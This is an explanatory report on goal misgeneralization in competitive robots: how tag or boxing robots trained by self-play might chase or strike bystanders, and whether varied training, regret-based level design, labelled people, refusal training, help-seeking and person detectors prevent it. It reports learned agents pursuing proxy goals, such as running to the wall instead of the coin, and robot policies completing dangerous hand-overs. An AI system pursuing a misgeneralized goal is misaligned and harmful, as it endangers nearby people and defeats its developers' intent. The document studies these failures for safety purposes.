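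Thousands of runs are practical only in simulation, and much of what a first version needs already exists. The benchmark Liu and colleagues built for CoMaTrack puts a walking person and two robot dogs in the same virtual buildings. Researchers could reverse the roles by training one dog to catch the other with no person present, then adding the person and counting how often the dog chases the person instead.

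## Whether varied training environments prevent the error

Developers already vary the simulation a good deal so that a robot can cope with conditions it has never met. Most of that variation gives the robot no reason to leave people alone, and some of it could make the robot more likely to chase them. Preventing the error depends on whether training includes anyone besides the opponent, and whether the robot loses reward for going after them. In simple computer games, including a modest share of comparable episodes was enough to correct the learned goal. Nobody seems to have tested this on a physical robot.

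### What developers vary

In domain randomization, the software draws a new setup, or level, for each of many simulated robots. One robot might get a slippery floor and another a delay in its motors. The robots practise, the software adjusts their shared policy to raise the average return, and then it draws new levels. Training therefore looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[V(π; θ)], with θ drawn from Λ

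where V is again the expected return and Λ is a distribution that the developers chose in advance. Λ stays fixed throughout, so a kind of level that they left out never appears, and one that they made rare stays rare.

Varied training environments mostly vary physical properties. For humanoids, *X-WBC* (2026) varies the floor's static friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6 and shifts the body's centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres. *MorFiC* (2026) pushes simulated four-legged robots every 15 seconds, at up to 1 metre per second, and delays their actions by up to six time steps. *GS-Playground* (2026) adds noise to each sensor's readings. The harshest setting in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) pushes the robot every 1 to 3 seconds. *RoboStriker* also varies only physical properties.

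Developers of image-based robots also vary colours, textures and lighting, and self-play varies the opponent's tactics. *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform for a physical two-player ball game, draws opponents from saved versions of the agent. Each version gets 0.9 times the weight of the next newer one, so a version from ten saves ago is about a third as likely to appear as the latest. Training against only the best opponent was unstable because the opponents varied too little. Drawing versions entirely at random worked about as well as the weighted draw.

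For a robot that might have learned to chase any moving body, these kinds of variation have very different effects:

| What varies | Example in the game of tag | What chasing any moving body costs in training |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Friction, mass, pushes, motor delays | Nothing, because the opponent is still the only moving body |
| Appearance | The opponent's colour or shape, the lighting | Nothing, but narrower goals such as "catch the grey robot" start to cost reward |
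| Who is present | A person walks through the square | Some reward, whenever the person is the easier catch |

Physical variation may even be a precondition for the error. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists training diverse enough to produce robust skills as a prerequisite for a policy to pursue the wrong goal competently. An agent trained in a very uniform environment tends to memorize a sequence of moves, which fails when anything changes. Competition can also build robust skills. OpenAI's simulated wrestlers stayed upright in a wind they had never encountered in training, while agents trained only to walk fell over immediately. A robot with balance that good could bump into a bystander, stay upright and keep going.

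### How varying the opponent's appearance could backfire

If the tag robot's opponent is always grey, a policy that catches only grey bodies earns full reward. If the developers instead give the opponent one of four colours at random, that policy earns about a quarter as much, and training favours policies that ignore colour. The same happens with every other feature they vary. The policy can still rely on features that all the opponents share, but fewer of these remain as the developers vary more.

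Whether varied training endangers people depends on which features the opponents still share. Varying only the colour of a four-legged opponent would probably be harmless and might even help, because the policy would have to rely on something else, such as shape, which distinguishes the opponent from a technician in grey overalls. Varying the body plan is riskier. If the opponents range from robot dogs to humanoids, they may have little in common except that they move by themselves and are about the size of the robot being trained, which is also true of people.

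Varying tactics could have a similar effect, since it makes a policy less likely to rely on any one way of moving. Of the Berkeley pursuers, the one trained on random movement adapted best to an unfamiliar evader.

Some evidence supports this widening, though none comes from robots that fight. AD-VAT, the camera-based tracker that tended to follow whatever moved, had trained with a randomized target and background. Brown and Young's agents also pursued more objects when their training goals had included more colours and shapes. However, agents trained on three or four different features always had two rounds of training instead of one, so longer training may explain part of the difference. These agents also trained on their goals one after another, whereas domain randomization mixes them.

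Adding a second body works differently, because the robot can now lose reward by choosing it. Brown and Young's model of their agents gives an idea of how. Some of the agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned nothing. For most of training, the model changes an agent's preferences roughly in the direction

(1 − P(goal)) × goal's features − P(distractor) × distractor's features

where each P is the probability that the agent goes to that object. Suppose a humanoid boxer goes to its opponent 60% of the time and to a referee 30% of the time. Features that only the opponent has, such as a metal shell, get a push of +0.4, and features that only the referee has get −0.3. An upright torso, which both have, gets only +0.1. If the boxer never approaches the referee, the negative term vanishes. The boxer therefore learns to leave referees alone only by sometimes going for them in training,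 which is a good reason to do that part in simulation.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

The best-known demonstration that training needs the right kind of variety uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin is the only way to earn reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on newly generated levels, so the obstacles varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

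Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error, and larger shares reduced it further. For a robot that plays tag, the obstacles correspond to friction and pushes, and the moved coin corresponds to an episode in which the opponent is not the easiest moving body to catch.

The agent's critic, which estimated during training how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. So developers who want to know whether a robot would chase people should test its behaviour as well as inspect its critic.

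A companion experiment used a maze in which a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when it was placed elsewhere afterward, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

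Training with people in only a few positions could leave a similar gap. If simulated bystanders always stood at the edge of the square, a robot might learn to ignore bodies at the edge but still attack a technician in the middle.

### Searching for levels where the policy does badly

Developers can't add training episodes for situations they don't think of. In regret-based environment design, a program called the designer looks for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy then trains on those levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the designer assigns every level the same value.

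Imagine a tag robot that has learned to chase the nearest moving body. With invented returns, the designer might find these levels:

| Level | Best possible return | Current return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bystander at the far end of the square | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Opponent behind a wall that no robot can pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bystander 1 metre away, opponent 3 metres away | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

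Only the last one gives the robot anything to correct. If such levels make up 2 in every 1,000 random draws, the wrong goal lowers the average training return by 0.002 × 0.7 = 0.0014, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can leave the error uncorrected. If the designer instead scores all 1,000 levels and keeps the ten with the highest regret, the two bystander levels become 20% of the training set. The wrong goal then lowers the average return by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, a hundred times as much. Once the robot stops chasing that bystander, the regret there falls, and the designer moves on to levels where regret is still high, perhaps one with a kneeling person.

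The designer picks levels for high regret instead of low reward because of cases like the walled-off opponent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried designers that picked the levels with the lowest return. In one maze game, unsolvable levels came to make up around 80% of the levels the designer stored under most settings, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

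### How well the search works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with regret-based design in three maze games, each with a proxy goal that agents could learn instead of the intended one. In some levels, called distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy reduces reward. The researchers varied the share of these levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none of them and with only them. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

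The experiments used two kinds of designer. A replay designer draws random levels, estimates the regret in each, and keeps up to 4,096 of those with the highest regret for further training. The other, ACCEL, also edits copies of its stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Result with regret-based design |
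|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at less |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at smaller shares than domain randomization |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depended on how accurately the designer estimated regret |

The game with keys and chests is a version of the earlier one with keys and boxes. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. To measure regret, the designer needs to know the best possible return in a level. When the designer calculated this exactly, ACCEL prevented the error in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000. When the designer estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the game with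 keys and chests.

An agent rarely gets a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so the designer underestimates the highest possible return and discards the levels that the agent most needs. The same could happen in tag. Suppose the robot has gone for the nearby bystander every time and never earned more than 0.1. The estimated regret is then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, although the true regret is 0.7. The designer would discard the level unless the robot caught the opponent once by luck, which would correct the estimate.

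These designers also could not find what the simulator never generated. When the starting share of distinguishing levels was zero, the main versions of ACCEL had none to copy. A further version, whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, found distinguishing levels even then. The equivalent edit in tag inserts a person, and someone has to think of bystanders in order to write it.

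The share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needs depends on how prominent each cue is in the agent's input, so robot developers couldn't simply copy the figure from these experiments. In the game with the dish, the input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the researchers included the dish's position only once, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. A robot's camera might also make the wrong cue more prominent, because a bystander close to the lens fills far more of the image than an opponent across the square. A robot might therefore need more distinguishing levels than these agents did.

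Longer training helped domain randomization a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the dish game's levels, it gradually stopped producing the error after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization reduced the error less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. The search also doubled the computing time in the two cheese games, from about 40 minutes per run without a designer to about 80 with one.

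An agent that does well on average can still fail in particular places. The team tested individual agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and some agents still failed when it was in certain positions. A robot could have a similar problem, so a test of whether it ignores a bystander should cover the whole arena.

### What the guarantee assumes

Regret-based design has a mathematical guarantee that ordinary training lacks. It aims for the policy with the smallest regret in the worst case:

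min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here G is the expected regret, and the designer may choose any mix of levels Λ. Under Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum will, when deployed, have an expected return within ε of the best possible on any mix of those levels.

If a policy can tell which level it is in, it could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A trained policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any level, and so on any mix of levels it meets in use. With ε = 0.01, the tag robot would lose at most 0.01. Under Theorem 1, it could lose more than 0.45 after ordinary training with the same tolerance.

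The designer doesn't have to find the exact worst case. If its choices fall short by up to 0.02, the bound rises only from 0.01 to 0.03. Three other assumptions are harder to meet when a robot is among people.

The theorem covers only levels the designer could have chosen, so its guarantee applies to bystanders only if the training software can generate levels that include them. If the simulator contains only two robots, a flag and some hurdles, the guarantee doesn't extend to a setting with a person in it.

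**The reward is right in those levels.** The guarantee limits lost reward rather than harm. If chasing a bystander always loses the robot 0.5 in reward, and its total loss is at most 0.01, it can chase bystanders in at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 2% of episodes. But if knocking somebody over on the way to a catch reduces the reward by only 0.02, through lost time, the limit is 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%. A designer would also have little reason to select a level where this happens, because its regret is so small. Developers would first have to add a penalty for hitting people.

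The guarantee assumes that the policy can tell the levels apart, but RoboStriker's twelve numbers are the same whether an opponent or a person supplied them. Suppose that punching an opponent earns 1 and holding back earns 0, while punching a person earns 0 and holding back earns 1. A policy that punches with probability p then has a regret of 1 − p when facing an opponent and p when facing a person. The worst-case regret is smallest at p = 0.5, so the safest policy by this standard would punch everybody half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such cases, with an extra term for regret that no policy can avoid. In this example, if every target in use were an opponent, the extra term would be 0.5, which would make the guarantee almost useless.

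In a game of tag, unlike in the maze games, the best possible return depends on how well the other robot plays, and in self-play the other robot keeps changing. A designer would probably have to make a particular saved opponent part of each level and estimate regret against that opponent.

### Better estimates, and trials on simulated robots

Later work has concentrated on estimating regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes in which a door occasionally blocks the only path, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Such mazes are rare among random levels and harder than the rest. One common estimate of regret is high where the agent did better than expected, so it can be low on levels the agent can't handle, where regret should be high. Another estimate requires the agent to have succeeded on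 the level at least once.

Their alternative estimates regret by comparing the highest return the critic predicted during a run with the return the agent actually got. If the tag robot's critic predicted 0.8 at the start and the robot then followed a bystander and got 0.1, the estimated regret would be about 0.7, even if the robot had never caught its opponent in that level. This estimate outperformed the older ones in the mazes.

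Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, because the critic may be too optimistic about an unsolvable level. This rule would also discard a level in which the robot has gone for the bystander every time, which could matter for bystanders' safety. Developers could avoid this by checking whether a simple scripted chaser that knows who the opponent is can make the catch.

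They also trained a designer that builds each maze while the agent explores it, which helped most in large mazes. In tag, a similar designer could send a person across the square just as the robot closed in on its opponent. But the agents in these mazes lacked a skill, and the researchers didn't test whether the method corrects a wrong goal.

The closest trial on robot bodies also measured skill. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. It tested each robot on four sets of terrain, for 20 comparisons in all. ACCEL was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 11 of them. A standard robotics method that gives each robot harder ground as it succeeds reached that level in 13. Replay by regret and plain domain randomization reached it in none.

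Much of the benefit seems to have come from starting with easy terrain. On one set of terrain, a simulated Unitree Go1 succeeded 34.9% of the time after plain randomization, 45.9% after replay by regret, and 61.6% after randomization over easy terrain alone. The large advantage of regret-based design in the maze games may therefore not carry over to robots. However, Gilewicz and colleagues varied only the terrain, and stumbling on stairs is a different problem from chasing a person mistaken for an opponent.

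Developers of competitive robots also have information that the designer programs lacked, because they already know people will be nearby. They don't need a search to discover bystanders and can put them in a tenth or more of the training levels. Plain domain randomization worked in all three maze games at such shares. A search would be more useful for finding which bystanders the robot still misidentifies, such as a technician bending over the opponent.

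## Whether training with people, teammates and bystanders prevents the error

Putting people into the training levels helps only if the policy can tell them from opponents and loses reward for going after them. Training of this kind worked well on a robot arm, which completed an unsafe hand-over to an infant mannequin 82% of the time before it practised refusing and 0% of the time afterwards. But the arm was following written instructions and had never learned to fight. The available methods tend to fail when a person closely resembles an opponent or when the robot's classifier gets the person wrong.

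### A label that is always right in simulation

RoboStriker can't learn to spare people because the twelve numbers it receives as input are the same for a person and an opponent. A thirteenth number, 1 for an opponent and 0 for anyone else, would remove that obstacle. A simulator can supply this number because it already stores whether each body is an opponent.

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much perfect information about people helps robots avoid hitting them. In its simulation, robot arms do jobs such as stacking bowls while an animated person uses the same table. The team compared two hand-programmed controllers that received the exact position of every object. One also received the person's pose, what the person was doing and what the robot should do next. That controller never hit the person, while the other hit the person in 30% of episodes.

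The extra information made almost no difference when the person was working nearby, where the two controllers succeeded 98% and 97% of the time. When the person picked up or blocked something the robot needed, the controller with the extra information still succeeded in nearly every trial, while the other almost never did. A label may therefore matter most when someone stands between the robot and its target, as a referee might.

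Suppose a simulated boxer earns 1 for punching an opponent, loses 10 for punching a person and gets 0 for holding back. The simulator labels each figure correctly, so the best policy punches whenever the label is "opponent". Even if the policy also receives camera images, they add no information about whom to punch, so training doesn't reward checking the label against them. A physical robot has to get its label from a classifier, which can mistake a person for an opponent.

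Suppose a technician in a grey padded jacket walks up to the physical robot, and the classifier labels the technician an opponent. The policy punches because it receives the same label as in thousands of training episodes in which punching was right. The camera image may clearly show a person, but the policy never learned to follow the image when it contradicts the label.

Developers could make the simulated labels wrong as often as the real ones. Suppose the classifier labels 2% of people as opponents and 95% of opponents correctly, and that 10% of the bodies within reach during a bout are people. The chance that a body labelled "opponent" is a person is then

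(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0023

or about 1 in 430. Punching still pays unless hitting a person costs more than about 430 times what hitting an opponent earns. With a penalty of 10, a policy trained on realistic labels would throw the same punch.

After the bout, perhaps 90% of the bodies in the cage are people. A body labelled "opponent" is then a person 16% of the time, and the penalty of 10 is enough to make holding back the better choice. The policy could learn this only if its training included realistic errors and it had an input showing whether a bout was under way. Even then, only a very large penalty would protect a referee during the bout.

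Small error rates also add up. A policy that selects a skill three times a second, like that of Rho and colleagues, makes 30 selections while a technician stands within reach for ten seconds. If each label had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Requiring three "opponent" labels in a row would help if errors were independent, but a jacket that causes one error will probably cause the next one too.

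### Practising around people who must be left alone

Zhou and colleagues also trained policies to imitate demonstrations, some with a person at the table and some without. Training with a simulated person raised success on tasks involving people from 10% to 15% and made little difference on other tasks. On a physical arm that had to empty a bin, it raised success from 13% to 33% when a person did part of the job. When the person inspected or held an object that the robot needed, the arm failed all 30 trials with or without this training. These comparisons don't show separately whether the robot hit people less often.

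Zhou and colleagues tested four learned policies in simulation, and the most skilled was not the safest either. A general-purpose model called π0 completed the most tasks, 19%, but hit the person in 21% of episodes. A simpler imitation-learning policy completed 10% of tasks and hit the person in 10% of episodes.

More demonstrations of good behaviour may not be enough. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, π0.5, to move a simulated arm around human hands holding objects. Using 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 reduced collisions only from 12.7% to 10.0% in tests with unfamiliar objects and hand positions. Every demonstration was free of collisions, so the model had no examples of what to avoid.

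Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) added such examples in *HazardArena*. They paired harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movement in the same scene, such as handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife. They first trained four models only on the harmless tasks. As the models got better at those, they also got better at completing the dangerous ones. Similarly, a boxing robot that gets better at hitting opponents could also get better at hitting people.

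The team then mixed in an equal number of refusals, in which the robot starts toward the task but returns to its resting position before doing any harm. On a physical arm running π0, the completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the rate for harmless tasks stayed about the same (46.0% and 47.4%). With the infant mannequin, the rate fell from 82% to 0%, though with 100 trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

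Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a robot can learn to withhold a skill from the wrong recipient. The boxing equivalent would put an opponent and a referee in the same spot and stance in different episodes, and reward the robot for punching only the opponent. But in the experiment, the written instruction also changed between the two tasks in a pair, so the policy could have learned to refuse certain wording. A boxing robot's instructions wouldn't change when a referee stepped in.

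In simulation, training π0 to refuse reduced dangerous completions from 33% to 4%. Most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked nearly alike, including the hand-over to a baby. The physical arm never completed that hand-over, and it is unclear why its results differed from the simulation. If the simulation is more representative, this training would be least reliable for a referee who looks like a humanoid opponent.

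### Naming the target

Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers make one by taking a model pretrained on images and text and fine-tuning it to output actions. An operator could tell such a robot to box the silver humanoid and leave people alone, or show it a picture of its opponent. This works only if the instruction influences the robot's actions strongly enough.

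Instructions often have surprisingly little effect on which object a robot reaches for. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put models in familiar simulated scenes and asked for a different object from the one they had practised with. The model π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the practised one in 65.6%. When the team removed the practised object from the scene in one set of tasks, the average rate at which three models touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. A boxing robot might similarly follow an instruction about whom to hit until its usual kind of opponent appears.

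*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let v be what the camera shows and ℓ the instruction. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known. If

H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

then the instruction can reduce uncertainty about the right action by at most ε. A policy that ignores language can therefore achieve a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that uses it, and training tends to favour the simpler policy. The loss from ignoring instructions can indeed be small in practice. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

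If every training episode shows one opponent and comes with the same instruction to box it, ε is zero and a policy can ignore the instruction without performing any worse in training. To make the policy use the instruction, developers would need to pair the same scene with different instructions, such as boxing the robot on the left, boxing the one on the right or boxing nobody. A policy can likewise ignore a picture of the target if there is only ever one body to hit.

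Fang and colleagues found a partial remedy that leaves the original model unchanged. They compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets how strongly the instruction changes the action. Suppose a robot would move its fist 10 centimetres toward its usual target without an instruction, and 4 centimetres when told to leave that target alone. With ω = 1.5, it moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 centimetre.

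The better of the method's two versions raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%, but π0.5 still touched the practised object in 52.2% of trials. Tests on a physical arm also showed gains. The method works by exaggerating the difference an instruction makes to the robot's action, so it can't help a policy that learned to ignore language completely.

### Whether knowing what a person is affects the action

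Pretraining on internet images teaches a model what people look like, but this helps only if the knowledge survives fine-tuning and influences the robot's movements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, tested this with emojis, which are common online but rare in robot training data. The pretrained model could identify about 89% of the test emojis. After fine-tuning, the model controlled a physical arm that had to touch the card showing the emoji named in its instruction. The arm reached a card in all 30 trials but chose the right one in only 11, about as many as random choice among three cards would give.

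The score rose to 26 out of 30 when the model also practised recognizing emojis during its robot training. In simulation, this practice helped only if the emojis appeared as printed cards on the table, not as the original digital images. Pictures of people taken by a competitive robot's own camera in the cage would therefore probably be more useful than ordinary photographs.

Developers can also freeze the pretrained part of the network so that it keeps everything it learned. This gave 20 correct choices out of 28, but in simulation such models took about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple movement that the ordinary model learned in 2,000 to 5,000. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) also describes fine-tuned models as largely losing their original abilities with images and language, and proposes restoring those abilities afterwards by merging the parameters of two models.

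Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing danger and acting on it. A separate vision-language model flagged 93% of tasks that could physically harm someone and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones. Yet robot policies built on this kind of model carried out dangerous tasks. The team suspects that training on actions suppresses or bypasses the knowledge of danger. But the model that flagged the tasks did not control the robot, so the robot's own network may have had less of this knowledge.

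Self-play could make the loss of recognition ability worse, because it involves huge numbers of episodes in which recognizing a person is never rewarded. A boxing policy that started from a pretrained model might gradually lose the ability. Mixing recognition practice into training, as Zhang and colleagues did, seems the most promising way to prevent this.

### Asking for help when the scene is unfamiliar

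A robot that doesn't know how to treat a person could stop and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this approach in CoinRun, the video game in which agents learn to run to the end wall instead of to the coin. When the agent was uncertain which action to take, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, took over for a step, and even a little of this help raised the score.

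The agent mostly asked for help too late, at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as asking when a program flagged an image as unusual. A boxing robot that behaved the same way might ask for help only after it had hit the referee without getting the expected points.

The likely reason is that the agent's internal activity didn't represent the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels. The one that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Because the coin had always been at the end wall in training, the agent never needed to detect it. A policy trained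 without people may likewise have no internal signal that changes when a person walks in.

A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, across 19 environments that included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

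Work on physical robots has focused on detecting failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from a robot model's internal activity and from whether each run succeeded. If success means landing a punch, punching a technician could count as a success. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors that need no examples of failure. One measures how far the network's internal activity is from what was usual in training, but it would miss a person whom the network doesn't represent.

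*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can confidently commit to a wrong plan, which a detector of erratic behaviour would miss. In *SAFECAST* (2026), alarm levels set using familiar scenes became unreliable when the scene or the instruction changed, and training the detector on deliberately altered examples helped. So a robot meant to ask for help when it encounters people probably still needs people in its training. It would also have to hold back its attack before asking, because nobody could answer before a punch landed.

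### Feedback from a language model

A language model might detect a flaw in the training that the developers have missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using GPT-4 to supervise an agent in the maze game where the cheese is always in or near the top right corner. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 some of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could be learning to go to that location instead of to the cheese.

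The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 judged which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to supply the reward while the agent finished its training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's results in new mazes for seven of the starting regions tested. It did not help when the region was so small that the cheese and the corner were in almost the same place, because the agent still had no way to tell the two goals apart in training. A robot that never meets a bystander in training would have the same problem, however good the feedback was.

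GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese 77% of the time. So a supervisor doesn't need to be good at boxing to recognize that a robot has hit the wrong target.

Later systems apply the idea to robots. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered successful robot runs to create examples of failure, then trained a vision-language model to recognize them. Adding the model's judgments to a robot controller raised task success in simulation and on physical robots. For a competitive robot, the altered examples would have to include well-aimed hits on people, since a model trained only on dropped objects and missed grasps might classify those hits as successes.

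### When "opponent" is a role

All these methods are easier to apply if opponents are robots and everyone else is a person, but people and robots can look alike. A referee in a helmet and body armour has a hard shell and an upright torso, like a humanoid opponent, so a classifier may well label the referee as a robot. It could also label a clothed humanoid as a person, which is a safer mistake because the robot only misses a chance to score. But if developers correct that mistake by training on many clothed humanoids, clothes stop being evidence that a body is human, and the classifier becomes more likely to mislabel people.

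Children may also be in danger if every simulated person is an adult, because the classifier could learn to recognize people by adult height and proportions. A child would then fit neither "person" nor "opponent" well, but a classifier with only those two labels would still assign one. Adding an "unknown" label and training the policy to leave unknown bodies alone would be safer, although the robot might then ignore some real opponents.

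Labels based on the kind of body fail when the opponent is a person, because a person can stop being an opponent without changing in appearance. Frankie LaPenna did this by calling off the last of the September cage fights in San Francisco. A pilot could understand that, but a policy with its target set to "person" would keep treating LaPenna as a target. The policy needs information about what each person is currently doing in the contest.

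The tag-playing robot MAX already has an input for its own current role. A similar input could record whether each nearby body is still taking part. Training would need episodes in which a player leaves in the middle of a chase and the robot loses reward if it keeps chasing that player.

Memory could make this training less effective. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that learned to follow an expert around coloured spheres. In some training episodes the expert disappeared partway through, and the agent learned to remember the expert's route and continue alone. This helps when the route stays correct, but a fighting robot that remembered who its opponent was could keep pursuing someone who had already quit.

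Someone also has to tell the robot each person's role. The referee could do this with a switch, or players could wear a transmitter that they turn off when they stop playing. Either signal can fail, so developers should sometimes remove it during training and reward the robot for treating everyone as a bystander until it returns. If the robot treated everyone as an opponent by default, a flat battery would make it treat the referee as an opponent.

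## Whether a separate person detector prevents the error

A person detector works outside the policy, whereas varied training and labelled people change what the policy learns. The detector uses a camera or another sensor to find people, and separate software then slows, redirects or stops the robot. This can protect a bystander even from a policy that has learned to chase anything that moves, because the software's commands override the policy's output. The method is much better suited to a four-legged robot that plays tag than to a humanoid boxer, because the boxer's opponent looks like a person and the boxer can fall over if it stops suddenly.

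### From the camera to a standstill

Suppose a technician walks up to a robot in the middle of a chase. Several things have to go right before the robot stops.

The person detector's sensor has to cover the spot where the technician is. The Berkeley pursuit robot has one camera with a limited field of view, and Bajcsy and colleagues' software receives no new measurement when the evader leaves that view. A safety system that treated "no measurement" as "no person" would let the robot keep moving while somebody approached from behind.

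The detector then has to find the technician in the image. It gives each possible person a confidence score between 0 and 1 and discards any that score below a threshold. A tracker may wait for two or three detections before it reports a new person. This keeps the robot from stopping for a shadow but delays its response to a real person. Next, the robot applies a rule, such as stopping if anyone is within 3 metres, and a wrong distance estimate can lead to the wrong action. Finally, the robot has to stop without falling on anyone.

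If each of these five steps worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and fail in about one approach in 20.

A person detector alone doesn't make a robot safe to be near, because its output protects people only if the robot is built to stop in response. In the Berkeley robot, a detector set to PERSON supplies the position that the robot runs toward. If the same output fed a stopping rule instead, it would keep the robot away from that person.

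Using one detector both to identify opponents and to stop the robot for people is also risky. If a classifier gives each body a single label and labels a technician "opponent", the policy treats the technician as a target and the safety stop doesn't trigger. Two separate systems should do better. If one mislabels 2% of people as opponents and the other misses 5% of people, both errors affect the same person 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time, provided that the errors are independent. But if both systems rely on shapes in camera images, a padded jacket that confuses one may confuse the other, and the figure could be as high as 2%. Using a different kind of sensor for the safety system would make shared mistakes less likely.

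### Five misses in a row

A detector that misses 5% of people in each frame may sound safe enough, because it gets another chance in the next frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. In practice, someone who is kneeling behind a robot in one frame is usually still kneeling there in the next. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in every frame because of their posture, and misses everyone else about 4% of the time. Its average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of five misses in a row is now about 1 in 100, which is more than 30,000 times as high. Extra frames don't help the people in that 1% until they move.

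In simulation, the Berkeley pursuer could run at 3 metres per second and chose its direction and speed five times a second, so it covered up to 0.6 metres between decisions and 3 metres in five. The robot has to detect a person from further away than that, because the person may be walking toward it and because braking takes time. Roughly,

distance needed = (robot's speed + person's speed) × reaction time + distance both cover during braking

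Suppose the robot moves at 3 metres per second towards a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, and the tracker needs two detections, which take 0.4 seconds. The gap shrinks by 4.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 metres before braking starts. If we assume the robot slows by 3 metres per second every second, it takes one second to stop, during which it covers 1.5 metres and the person 1.4. The total is about 4.7 metres, slightly more than the side of the square in which MAX played tag, and each further missed frame adds 0.9 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the limit MAX's developers set, the total would be only about 1 metre, and the person would cover most of that. Slowing the robot down may therefore help more than improving the detector.

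A boxing robot gives a detector much less time to act. A glove moving at 10 metres per second crosses half a metre in 0.05 seconds, a quarter of the time between the Berkeley robot's decisions. A detector that reported five times a second could rarely interrupt a punch, so it would have to prevent the robot from starting one whenever a person was near.

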